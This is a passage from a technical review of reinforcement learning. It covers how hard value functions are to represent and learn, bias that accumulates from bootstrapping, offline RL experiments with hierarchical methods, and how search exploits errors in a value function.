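With H = 4 and k = 2, the leaf function only has to check whether the third and fourth digits are both 1. From any state, exactly one of the four possible pairs of actions leads to a state that passes this check, and that pair is the best one. The leaf function needs 8 pieces, while the policy has 32. The function in the proof gives a value of 8 to states that pass the check and 0 to all others, although no state in this world can be worth more than 4. These values are badly wrong as predictions of the return, but they lead to the right action every time, just as a leaf value of 900 would at the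 junction.

Planning shifts the complexity from a stored function to a search that the planner must repeat for every decision. The number of action sequences to search doubles with every step the planner looks ahead.

Dong and colleagues turned this idea into a planner called BOOTS. It simulates k steps and uses action values learned by another method as the leaf values, as in the H-step score. BOOTS is used only after training, when the finished system acts.

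They first checked whether complicated policies arise without careful design. They generated 1,000 problems with random rules of at most four straight pieces and computed each problem's best policy over ten steps. In 8.6% of the problems, the policy had more than 100 pieces. A second generator made the rules zigzag more to raise the chance of complicated policies. In 68.7% of its problems, the policy had more than 1,000 pieces.

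In one of these zigzag problems, the best policy had 765 pieces and the optimal action values had about 40,000. DQN, a standard method for learning action values, did not get close to the best return even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs. Adding BOOTS with only three steps of planning brought it close. Dong and colleagues concluded that the network could not represent a good enough function. But one hidden layer of 16,384 units can produce 16,385 pieces, more than a 765-piece policy needs, so training may have failed to find suitable weights.

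The evidence from simulated robots is weaker. Planning four steps ahead with BOOTS clearly improved results on the Humanoid task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to compare learning methods. BOOTS helped little on simpler tasks, and planning 16 steps ahead worked badly, probably because errors in the learned model built up. On other robot tasks, including turning a cube in a simulated hand, BOOTS sped up learning but gave no further improvement once the underlying method had trained for long enough. Planning seems to have made up for values that were still poorly trained on those tasks. Dong and colleagues found no realistic task whose optimal action values were too complicated for a sufficiently large network.

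### Measuring complexity with circuits

Counting pieces works only for functions made of straight lines. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) measures complexity with logic circuits instead, since computers store every state as a string of 0s and 1s. A circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its size is the number of gates and inputs, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

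A function belongs to the class *AC0* if circuits of a fixed depth can compute it for inputs of any length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each gate may take any number of inputs. Checking whether every digit is 0 is in AC0, because a layer of NOT gates and one AND gate can do it. Parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s is even, is not in AC0, because a fixed-depth circuit for it needs a number of gates that grows exponentially with n.

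Zhu and colleagues used parity to build a simple example. The state is a string of n digits, each action flips two of them, and the system receives a reward when all the digits are 0. One action can turn 0110 into 0000, but no sequence of actions can do the same for 0111, because each action changes the number of 1s by two or leaves it the same. The rules are in AC0, but the optimal value is above zero only when the number of 1s is even, so a circuit that computes the value would also solve parity.

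Their main result covers a broader family called majority MDPs, in which the system goes through a string of digits and may flip each one to match a target. Every flip takes a step, so the remaining reward depends on how many digits were wrong. Again, the rules are in AC0 but the optimal action values are not. Neural networks can count digits easily, though, because each unit adds up its inputs. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers and a moderate width can represent these values, so they looked for problems that are hard for such networks too.

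### From the model to the policy to the value

Feng and Zhong used two well-known groups of hard problems, called *P-complete* and *NP-complete*. A yes-or-no problem is in the class *P* if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The P-complete and NP-complete problems are the hardest in their classes, because every other problem in the class can be translated into them. Computer scientists widely believe that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, and that P-complete problems must be solved largely one step after another, so doing many steps in parallel would not speed them up much. This matters for neural networks, which do most of their work in parallel.

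The best-known NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a formula such as

(A or B or not C) and (not A or not B or C)

Here, making A true and B false satisfies both brackets. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to consider.

Feng and Zhong turned the problem of whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied into a decision process. The state holds the formula, the current setting of each variable and a step counter. The system first chooses either to give up, which earns a reward of 0.5 at the end, or to try. If it tries, it sets the variables to true or false one at a time, and at the end it receives 1 if the formula is satisfied and 0 if not. The model only has to change one variable, advance the counter and check the clauses, all of which is in AC0. But the best first action is to try if the formula can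 be satisfied and to give up otherwise, so computing the best policy or the optimal action values at the start is NP-complete.

Values are hard to compute when many steps remain. Once every variable has a setting, the value is just the final reward, which is easy to compute. At the first decision, even a planner with a perfect model of the simple rules may have to search through a vast number of settings.

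In another process, the value is harder to predict than the policy is to follow. The state contains a logic circuit with fixed inputs and the gate outputs computed so far. Each action picks a gate and fills in its output if the gate's inputs are known. The reward is 1 if the circuit's final output is 1. The policy can simply work through the gates in order, without knowing the final output in advance. The value at the start depends on that output, so predicting it means evaluating the whole circuit, which is a P-complete problem.

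| Decision process | Model | Best policy | Optimal action values at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a formula | AC0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evaluating a circuit | AC0 | AC0 | P-complete |

Together, the two processes suggest that the model is simplest, the policy is harder, and the value is hardest. If the common beliefs about these complexity classes are right, networks with a fixed number of layers and a moderate width can represent every AC0 entry in the table and none of the others. The result also applies to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

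Part of the order holds in general. The policy cannot be much harder to represent than the optimal action values, provided there are not too many actions, because comparing those values is enough to find the best action. The model, however, is not always the simplest to represent. As Dong and colleagues note, part of the state may follow very complicated rules that never affect the reward. For example, a robot's camera might show a busy street through a window. Predicting the next image would be hard, but the value function could ignore the street. Feng and Zhong also accept that the order can fail, although they suspect such cases are unusual in practice.

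Both teams tested the order on MuJoCo tasks by training small networks to reproduce each function. Zhu and colleagues found much larger errors for the action values than for the model or the rewards on all five of their tasks. Feng and Zhong also tested the policy and found the full order on all four of their tasks, at every network size they tried. These tests show that small networks copied learned values less accurately than the rules of the simulator. They provide little evidence about the true optimal values, which nobody knows for these tasks. The values Zhu and colleagues used as targets came from a trained critic, so a network of the same size and design could represent them exactly.

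### Long horizons and small differences

The order does not show how the discount factor affects difficulty. Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, showed that for a fixed discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and R, the possible optimal value functions are exactly the functions with values between 0 and R/(1 − γ). Any such function is the optimal value function of a problem in which each state leads back to itself and gives a reward of (1 − γ) times the desired value at every step.

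Rademacher complexity measures how well the members of this set can match a random pattern of +1s and −1s over the states. It equals R/(2(1 − γ)), regardless of the number of states. With R = 1, it is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Much of this growth comes from the larger scale of the values. If we multiply all the values by 1 − γ, the complexity is R/2 for every discount factor.

Their result on *action gaps*, the differences in value between the actions in a state, is more informative. Suppose the system can get from any state in a region to any other within D steps on average. A bad action then costs little more than a delay, because the system can go back and continue from the best state. If the best state in the region is worth V_max, no action gap there can exceed

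(1 − γ^(D+1)) V_max

If V_max is 10 and D is 4, the largest possible gap is 4.1 at γ = 0.9, 0.49 at γ = 0.99 and 0.05 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.999, a network whose values are off by 0.1 could easily pick the wrong action, even though each estimate would be within about 1% of the truth. The gaps may not shrink if a bad action is irreversible, or if a longer horizon also raises V_max, as it does when rewards keep coming.

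Lehnert and colleagues tested this on a task where an agent collects fruit on a 5 × 5 grid. They computed the true value of all 1,386,375 states and trained networks directly on these values, so errors in reinforcement learning could not affect the result. An agent that moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest predicted value did badly when the discount factor γ was very low or very high. At low γ, values far from any fruit were all close to zero. At high γ, the differences between neighbouring cells were small compared with the values themselves. A larger network did well over a wider range of γ than a smaller one, which got much worse from about γ = 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that training difficulties could also explain part of this pattern.

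Lowering γ can change which action is best, as it does at the junction when γ falls below 0.56, so it is not always a solution. Lehnert and colleagues suggest dividing the world at bottlenecks, such as doorways, and giving each part its own value function with a shorter horizon.

### When the values are simple but hard to find

A value function can also be easy to represent but hard to find. Shannon's chess formula is *linear*, meaning it is a weighted sum of features. Suppose we knew that the optimal values in a problem had exactly this form, with d known features but unknown weights. The d weights would then be enough to specify the whole value function.

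RL Theory's *Function Approximation*, a set of lecture notes, describes such features as a hint to the planner. The hope is that a planner with a simulator could work out the weights quickly, even in a world with infinitely many states, and then choose good actions by looking one step ahead. With correct values for enough states, finding the weights would be an ordinary problem of fitting a formula to data. But a simulator gives only the next reward and the next state. To get a correct value from it, the planner would already need a good way to choose actions from that state to the end.

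Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, studied planners that must find good actions in every problem whose optimal action values are linear in the given features. They proved that any such planner will, in some problems, need a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with the number of features or the number of steps in the task, whichever gives the smaller total.

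The construction hides the weights among a huge number of actions. Each action has its own list of features, and the lists are almost unrelated, so the planner learns very little about the rest by trying one. One action's list is the same as the hidden weights, which makes that action better than the others. Its advantage is large early in the task, but the planner would have to find that action among exponentially many alternatives. The only rewards are random and come at the last step, when the advantage is so small that the planner would need an enormous number of samples to detect it.

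Exponential growth doesn't require a huge number of actions. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, proved that the number of calls can still grow exponentially when the number of actions is the fourth root of the number of features or the square root of the number of steps, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, this is 10 actions. The growth is slower than in the earlier result, but the result applies whether the state values or the action values are linear.

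If the number of actions is fixed, planning becomes manageable in several of these cases. When the optimal state values are linear, the number of calls the TensorPlan planner needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and steps. The exponent rises with the number of actions, so the guarantee is of little practical use when there are many. For linear action values, Weisz and colleagues could prove the same only when each action from a given state always leads to the same next state.

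Other assumptions make the problem much easier. If both the rewards and the next states are deterministic, a planner can learn the weights from its mistakes. When a prediction is wrong, the exact result removes at least one unknown, so the planner can make at most d such mistakes in a problem with d features. Planning is also fast when the values of all policies, not just the best one, are linear in the features.

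Planning can still be fast when this last condition holds only approximately. According to Weisz and colleagues, if a linear formula with d features can match the values of every policy to within ε, a planner can quickly find a policy that falls short of the best by roughly √d × ε. With 100 features, that is about ten times the formula's error. If the shortfall must stay close to ε, the number of calls becomes exponential again.

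## Learning values from other value estimates

Neither a simulator nor a robot's log supplies correct values for a network to learn from. The network can instead learn from the return that the system went on to collect, or from its own estimate of the next state's value. Training on its own estimates lets the network learn more from recorded data, but an error in one estimate then passes into others.

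### From the Bellman equation to a training rule

*Temporal-difference (TD) learning* turns the Bellman equation into a training rule. When the system moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, the *TD target* for V(s) is r + γV(s′). The difference between the target and the current estimate is the *TD error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where the step size α is a small fraction. This update is called bootstrapping because its target contains another value estimate.

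Suppose every estimate starts at 0, the step size is 0.5 and the system always goes right at the junction. On the first trip, only the step out of s₄ brings a reward, so the estimate for s₄ rises to 5 and the others stay at 0. On the second trip, the estimate for s₃ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The reward affects one earlier state with each trip, so the estimate for the junction stays at 0 until the fifth trip.

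The *Monte Carlo* method, which trains on observed returns, would have given every state on the path a correct target after one trip. Observed returns are unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the value of the policy that produced them, but they are noisy. If the system chooses left or right at random, each trip from the junction returns either 1 or 6.561, and it takes about 770 trips before the average is typically within 0.1 of the true value, 3.78. The average also describes only the random policy, so more trips will not bring it to 6.561, the value under the best policy.

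TD learning can get around this. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, trains action values towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The recorded step only has to include the reward for an action and the state it led to. Taking the maximum values that state as if the best choices were made from there on, even if the recorded system chose badly. Learning about one policy from the behaviour of another is called *off-policy* learning, and it lets a system learn a better policy than the one that produced its data.

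Changing V(s) in a table of values leaves V(s′) alone, but a network computes both from the same weights, so each update to V(s) also moves the target computed from V(s′). Many systems therefore compute the target with a *target network*, a delayed copy of the network. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) moved the copy's weights 0.5% of the way towards the current network's after each update, so the copy took about 140 updates to close half of any gap. The delay makes the target steadier but slows the spread of new information.

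### How errors grow

Suppose each backup, meaning each use of a TD target, adds a small bias b. The next state's estimate already contains an error of its own, so the total error e settles where e = b + γe, which gives

e = b/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.01 added at each backup approaches a total of 1. If the only reward is a 1 for reaching a goal, that error is as large as the whole range of possible values. An equal error in every value would not change any decisions, but this error grows with distance from the end, from about 0.10 after 10 backups to 0.63 after 100. A planner could therefore prefer a long route only because its value has accumulated more bias.

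Taking a maximum creates a bias even if the individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target uses the higher estimate, so on average it is 0.056 too high. With ten equally good actions, it is 0.154 too high. If this happens at every state, the two-action bias accumulates to about 5.6 at γ = 0.99.

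*Double Q-learning* reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and taking its value from another, which is unlikely to make the same overestimate. Other systems train two networks and use the lower estimate, which can make values too low. For a single action with the errors above, the lower of two estimates is on average 0.056 below the true value. Park and colleagues used the lower estimate on most of their robot tasks and found that ten networks did no better than two.

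Estimates can also grow without limit. For example, a network with a single adjustable weight w might represent the values of two states as w and 2w. The first state leads to the second and there are no rewards, so the correct weight is 0. At γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w and the TD error is 0.8w. With a step size of 0.1, an update changes the weight to w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w. If the learner updates only the first state, w grows by 8% with each update and is about 2,200 times its original size after 100.

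Also updating the second state would prevent this. If that state leads to the end of the task, its target is 0, and one update there multiplies w by 0.6. A system that learned from its own complete trips would update both states equally often, and w would shrink. The estimates diverge because the data contain one state without the other, which can happen in off-policy learning. Sutton and Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data the "deadly triad". A target network only slows the growth here. While it holds its copy of the weight at 1, training moves the current weight towards 1.8. Once the copy is updated to 1.8, the next target is 3.24.

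### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues tested whether more data and larger networks could overcome these problems in *offline* reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out. They chose four simulated robot tasks that, to their knowledge, no offline method had come close to solving. In one, a robot arm had to move eight cubes to given positions. In two others, an arm had to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out, one with 20 buttons and one with 24. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze.

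For each task, they generated up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties by giving the systems exact positions instead of camera images and using test goals that resembled situations in the recordings.

They compared four standard methods. One only imitated the recorded actions. Two, IQL and SAC+BC, learned action values by TD, and SAC+BC also penalised its policy for straying from the recorded actions. The fourth, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), learned values without TD. All four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes. SAC+BC had a 16% success rate in each button puzzle, and every success was on the same one of five test goals.

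The same methods generally improved with more data when there were only two cubes or 16 buttons, so they could learn from this kind of recording. Park and colleagues then trained SAC+BC with networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times larger than before, which took eight days. This helped on some tasks but not with the cubes. Transformers, lower learning rates, slower target networks, larger batches and five times more training did not fix the problem either, although several of these helped in the maze.

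A smaller experiment separated the length of the task from its other difficulties. In a "combination lock" with up to 4,096 states in a row, one of two actions moves the system forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting, so a state k steps from the goal has a value of −k. The correct action for each state is chosen at random, and the network has to learn them all.

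Park and colleagues compared ordinary one-step DQN with a version whose targets contained 64 recorded rewards followed by a value estimate. From the far end of the longest lock, the one-step method needs a chain of about 4,100 backups to reach the goal, and the 64-step method needs 64. As the lock got longer, the one-step method's success rate fell faster.

The two methods had similar TD errors, but the one-step method's action values were much further from the true values, which Park and colleagues knew exactly. Its errors increased with distance from the goal, as expected if bias accumulates. Larger networks and slower updates brought little or no improvement. But the experiment favored the 64-step method, because half of the recorded runs contained only correct actions. Runs recorded from a less consistent system would have added that system's mistakes to its targets.

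### Why a low TD error proves little

The TD error compares an estimate with a neighbouring estimate, and both can be wrong. In the combination lock, suppose the network estimates −1.01k for a state k steps from the goal. The target is −1 − 1.01(k − 1), which differs from the estimate by only 0.01 at every state. But 4,000 steps from the goal, the estimate is off by 40.

The *Bellman error* is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) found that it is only weakly related to the error in the values, even if one checks every state and action, because errors on the two sides can cancel.

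Bellman error can rank two value functions in the wrong order. At γ = 0.99, if every value is 10 too high, the Bellman error is 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1. If the values are alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low along a path, the Bellman error is 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.2. The second function has twice the Bellman error, although the errors in its values are 100 times smaller. A low Bellman error at every state does limit the error in the values, but at γ = 0.99 that error can still be up to 100 times the largest Bellman error.

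Even that guarantee fails when the data is incomplete. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on a finite set of data. Suppose the recordings from the junction include the steps out of s₁, s₂ and s₃ but not the rewarded step out of s₄. Values of 20 for s₄, 18 for s₃, 16.2 for s₂ and 14.58 for s₁ then give a TD error of zero on every recorded step, although they are all twice the correct values. The training error would not reveal this fault, so an engineer would have to compare the estimates with returns that the system actually collects.

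### When failure does not show which choice was wrong

Some problems are hard for this kind of learning even when the learner handles uncertainty ideally. *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2025) constructs such problems from the formula task that Feng and Zhong used, but removes the option of giving up. The only reward is a 1 for satisfying the formula, which combines K independent sub-problems. The first K decisions set the first variable of each sub-problem, and each of these variables has only one value that allows a solution.

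The learner starts with a large collection of candidate value functions. It chooses each setting according to how many candidates predict that a solution is still possible. After a failed attempt, it discards the candidates that violate the Bellman equation on the states it visited. Each failure rules out at most one of the 2^K combinations of first choices, without identifying which choice was wrong. The expected number of attempts is therefore at least 2^(K−1), which is 524,288 for 20 sub-problems.

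A conventional logic solver does not have this difficulty. When an attempt fails, it combines the conflicting conditions into a new one. For example, "A or B" and "not A or C" together imply "B or C". The new condition contains only variables from the sub-problem that caused the conflict, so the solver can work on each sub-problem separately.

Pinon and colleagues also analysed *hindsight experience replay*, which treats states the system happened to reach as its goals. Here, those states are partial settings of the variables that the learner can already reach, so the extra training adds nothing.

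The result applies to practical systems only as far as its assumptions hold. The initial candidates must do no better than a coin toss on each of the K first choices. A network that had learned to guess each one correctly 90% of the time would get all 20 right in about 12% of attempts, so it would need about eight tries on average. The candidates must also treat the sub-problems as independent. Pinon and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning systems rarely use this kind of idealised learning, and that hindsight replay with more abstract goals might avoid the problem. Solving one particular sub-problem could be such a goal.

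They still expect the limitation to affect deep Q-learning, theorem provers and AlphaZero. AlphaZero is an awkward example, because its value network learns from the final results of games instead of from its own estimates. A learner trained on observed returns would receive the same zeros after the same failures, so the theorem seems to be more about uninformative feedback than about bootstrapping.

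### Using more recorded steps

The simplest way to limit accumulated bias is to use fewer backups. An *n-step return* adds up n recorded rewards before it uses a value estimate. It is the planner's H-step score with n recorded steps in place of H simulated ones. If each backup still adds a bias of b, the total settles at b/(1 − γⁿ). At γ = 0.99 and n = 50, a bias of 0.01 per backup grows to about 0.025, instead of the 1 it would reach with one-step returns.

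Longer returns are noisier, as *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and they include the recorded system's later mistakes. Suppose a robot picks up a cube correctly but drops it ten steps later. A 50-step target includes the drop and so lowers the estimated value of the pickup, while a one-step target can value the pickup by the best continuation. A learner can correct for this by giving less weight to segments that its own policy would have been unlikely to produce, but many practical systems leave out the correction because they learn faster without it.

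Uncorrected n-step returns also make the value harder to interpret. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that when these returns come from recorded data, it is unclear which policy the value describes. The target follows the recorded behaviour for n steps and the learned policy after that, and the next state's estimate already contains the same mixture.

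Several recent methods try to keep the benefit of longer returns without this bias:

- A critic can estimate the value of a whole sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*. The rewards in the target then follow from the actions the critic is judging. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) gives a condition under which this leads to nearly optimal behaviour. Roughly, the recorded actions must not depend on chance events within the chunk. The method suits worlds where actions have predictable results, but a robot that commits to a chunk cannot react until it ends.
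- *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) trains an ordinary one-step critic and pulls its estimates towards those of a chunked critic. The one-step critic can still combine good parts of different recordings. The cost is a second critic and some of its bias.
- *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) uses long segments only as a check. An optimal value can't be lower than the expected return from following the recorded actions and then acting optimally, so the method penalises estimates that break such limits. It needs no extra networks and improved steadily with segments of up to 64 steps, but rewards spread back more slowly than with n-step returns.
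- *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) simulates the n steps with a learned model, so that the rewards come from the current policy. This brings back the model errors that limit long simulations in a planner. Predicting a chunk at a time reduces them, because the method calls the model less often.

### Hierarchy and SHARSA

Chunks shorten the chain of backups only by a constant factor. For longer tasks, *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) adds a higher level that chooses intermediate goals. Park and colleagues had already built a simple system of this kind, SHARSA.

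SHARSA's upper level proposes 32 subgoals, which resemble states that the recorded system reached 25 or 50 steps after a similar position. A critic trained on n-step returns estimates the value of each subgoal, and SHARSA picks the one with the highest estimate. The lower level then imitates the recorded actions that led to such a subgoal. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses values to choose among 32 candidate actions at the lower level.

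The table shows the percentage of test goals reached. The systems learned from a billion transitions on the first three tasks and from 100 million in the maze.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, one-step targets | 0% | 16% | 16% | 36% |
| SAC+BC, n-step returns | 0% | 71% | 36% | 91% |
| Hierarchical imitation, no values | 27% | 5% | 4% | 27% |
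| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | 16% | 98% | 72% | 68% |

Changing SAC+BC's targets while keeping the same network greatly improved its performance on three tasks. This is the best evidence that long chains of backups had been limiting its performance. On the cube tasks, however, a hierarchy that imitated the recordings without any value estimates did at least as well as SHARSA, whose success rate fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion.

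Part of the difficulty lies in the policy. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) gave policies a perfect planner that supplied a series of nearby subgoals. Imitation policies trained on distant goals were much worse at reaching these subgoals than those trained on nearby goals. Imitation policies use no value estimates, so bootstrapping cannot explain the result. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a distant goal contains little information about the next action. For example, a robot may be able to place three objects in any of six orders and end with the same arrangement. The policy therefore learns to rely less on its goal. Policies trained with value estimates were less affected.

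SHARSA also depends on the quality of its recordings, because it assumes that short recorded segments are close to the best way of getting from one subgoal to the next. Double SHARSA relaxes this assumption somewhat. SHARSA's critic predicts the return of the recorded behaviour, so a subgoal with a high value isn't necessarily the best one for a system that acts optimally. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that using two levels reduces the accumulation of errors but doesn't eliminate it.

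### When short segments hide the outcome

Shortening the horizon can also remove the information a learner needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) studied learners that see only segments of H steps. In one example, the system chooses left or right and then passes through a long corridor. The reward at the end is 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. If every training segment starts after the choice and ends before the reward, the segments look the same in both cases. The learner then cannot tell a good policy from a bad one, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

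In another example, a greedy action earns 1 at each of the first H + 1 steps, but taking it even once brings a large penalty at the end. With H = 10 and a penalty of 1,000, always taking the greedy action returns 11 − 1,000 = −989, while never taking it returns 0. A learner that counts only the rewards before the penalty will choose the greedy policy. In a third example, the left and right choices lead to different states, but the network represents those states alike until after the segment ends.

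Nidadala and Guthi call a problem *H-sufficient* if policies with different returns always produce different patterns of visible segments. A learner restricted to these segments can be sure to find the best policy only if the problem is H-sufficient.

They count n-step returns and hierarchies among the methods at risk, but their examples do not apply directly to methods that put a value estimate at the end of each segment. In the greedy example, the state records whether the system has ever been greedy, so bootstrapping could carry the penalty back from each segment to the one before it, provided the recordings include the end of the task. A learner without such an estimate makes the same mistake as the three-step planner did at the junction without a leaf value. Bootstrapping lets a short segment reflect later events, so removing it would avoid accumulated bias but lose information about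 those events.

### Changing the discount, the loss or the method

A smaller discount factor reduces accumulated bias, but it also changes the task. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) uses smaller discount factors only to help a network learn useful features. It trains four value networks with discount factors (γ) of 0.75, 0.917, 0.971 and 0.99. Each network after the first adds the previous one's internal activations to its own, but its training error cannot alter the previous network. Only the last network, with γ = 0.99, influences the system's actions, so the task stays the same.

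Short-horizon networks should have steadier targets. A change of 1 in an estimate 32 steps ahead can move the target by 0.725 at γ = 0.99 but by only 0.034 at γ = 0.9. Che and colleagues found that the targets of the first three networks did change less during training than when all four used γ = 0.99.

The chain improved the typical result on 40 of 57 Atari games. The median gain was modest, about 5% of the difference between random and human play. A single network with as many parameters as all four did worse than the chain, so parameter count alone does not explain the gain. In simulated robot control, the chain finished ahead in 465 of 720 comparisons, but on average it was behind during the first half of training. It also needs four networks and added about 12% to training time on Atari. Steadier targets can still be wrong, and the last network can still accumulate bias because it still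 bootstraps at γ = 0.99. Interpreting that network also requires examining the three that feed into it.

Another remedy changes how training measures an error. If the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal, every value lies between 0 and 1, and a network can treat it like a probability. Park and colleagues trained such values with binary cross-entropy, a loss that is standard for yes-or-no classification:

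loss = −y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x)

Here x is the estimate and y is the target. The loss is more sensitive to small differences between low values, which matter when the goal is far away. If the target is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, the loss is about 0.0004 above its minimum. For the same gap near 0.5, the loss is only 0.000002 above its minimum, whereas squared error is the same in both cases.

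In Park and colleagues' tests, cross-entropy generally gave better results than squared error. But it requires values with known limits, and training still relies on bootstrapping. SAC+BC failed on the cubes and most of the button goals even though it used cross-entropy. Park and colleagues also tried HL-Gauss, which divides the range of possible values into intervals and trains the network to predict a probability for each, but it brought no significant improvement in early tests.

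CRL does not use TD. It trains a network to distinguish states that the recorded system later reached from states picked at random. Its training targets contain no value estimates, so bias cannot accumulate from one state to the next. With 100 million transitions, CRL reached 76% of the goals in the maze, against 36% for one-step SAC+BC, although CRL's results varied widely between training runs. With a billion transitions, it reached none of the goals in the cube tasks and only 19% and 12% in the two button puzzles.

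Like other methods based on observed outcomes, CRL learns the value of the recorded behaviour, not of the best policy. In theory, a perfectly trained CRL network outputs the logarithm of that value plus an unknown constant that depends on the goal. This output can rank actions for a single goal, but a planner could not add it to its simulated rewards as a leaf value.

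## When search finds the errors in a value function

Checking a value function on randomly chosen states mostly reveals its typical errors. A planner is a harder test because it compares hundreds or thousands of states and acts on the one with the highest estimate, so an overestimate is more likely to determine its action than an underestimate of the same size.

### Ten equally good leaves

Suppose a planner compares ten leaves that are all really worth 5. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One set of estimates might be

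3.5, 4.0, 4.4, 4.6, 4.9, 5.1, 5.3, 5.7, 6.0, 6.5

The estimates average 5, so the value function has no overall bias. But the planner chooses the last leaf, which has an estimate of 6.5, and receives 5. Over many such decisions, the chosen estimate is too high by an average of 1.54. The average excess rises to 2.51 with 100 leaves and 3.24 with 1,000. The same effect inflates Q-learning's targets during training, but here it occurs when the planner acts, even if training added no bias.

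The excess does no harm when the leaves are equally good. But if one leaf is really worth 6 and the other nine are worth 5, the planner picks the best one only about 34% of the time.

Uneven errors also bias the planner toward the states it evaluates least accurately. Suppose all ten leaves are again worth 5, but five are familiar states whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and five are unfamiliar states whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The planner then picks an unfamiliar state about 95% of the time.

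### Rare teams in a video game

In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in Heroes of the Storm, a video game in which two teams of five draft characters, called heroes, before a match. They trained a value function on 1.94 million recorded drafts to predict the winner from the two teams' heroes, and used Monte Carlo tree search to choose heroes.

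In 63% of the teams the search produced, some trio of heroes had appeared together fewer than 25 times in the training data, compared with 5% of human teams. But the value function was no less accurate on rare teams. Using 260,539 later games, the researchers measured how much of the effect it predicted from how well the heroes combined, beyond their individual strengths, showed up in the results. It was 92% for rare teams and 87% for common ones. The clearest error came from selecting teams for their high estimates. For the tenth of human teams whose combinations the value function rated highest, its estimates were about 1.45 percentage points too high, whether the teams were rare or common.

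People had chosen to play these rare teams, but the search picked from a narrower range. A single trio, which had appeared 13 times among 3.73 million training teams, was in 22% of the search's teams. An average over all rare human teams is weak evidence about that trio, so Segan and colleagues also built simulated worlds from the data, in which they knew every team's true value. Replacing the value function with these true values raised the search's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.6.

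A flaw in training made the problem much easier to see. When the network's input statistics included the results of the games it was learning to predict, its estimates became overconfident. Search then raised the network's own scores for the teams being optimized, while independently trained models' scores for the same teams fell.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Looking further ahead often corrects a bad estimate. *PureTD* (2026) describes a backgammon program with a learned value function. The program's error rating, measured by another program, fell from 0.80 without look-ahead to 0.40 with one level and 0.29 with two. An extra level helps when its estimates are more accurate than the ones they replace. It helps most when it reaches the end of the game, where the search can use the actual result.

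In the early 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect they called *lookahead pathology*. Suppose a game has two moves in every position, each final position is won or lost independently of its neighbours, and the evaluation misjudges 10% of positions at every depth. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lose, so misjudging either move makes it look won, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The error rate for won positions falls to about 7%, but both moves from a lost position lead to positions won for the opponent, so the error grows again at the next level up. If 38% of positions at every level are lost for the player to move, the overall error rate rises from 10% without search to 14% after two levels, 19% after four and 32% after eight.

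Real games differ from this one in two ways. First, neighbouring positions usually have similar values, since a player who is a rook ahead will probably still be ahead after the next move. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), this dependence removes the pathology. Second, real games can end early. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (first published in 1985), Abramson (2013) ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it detected them at various levels.

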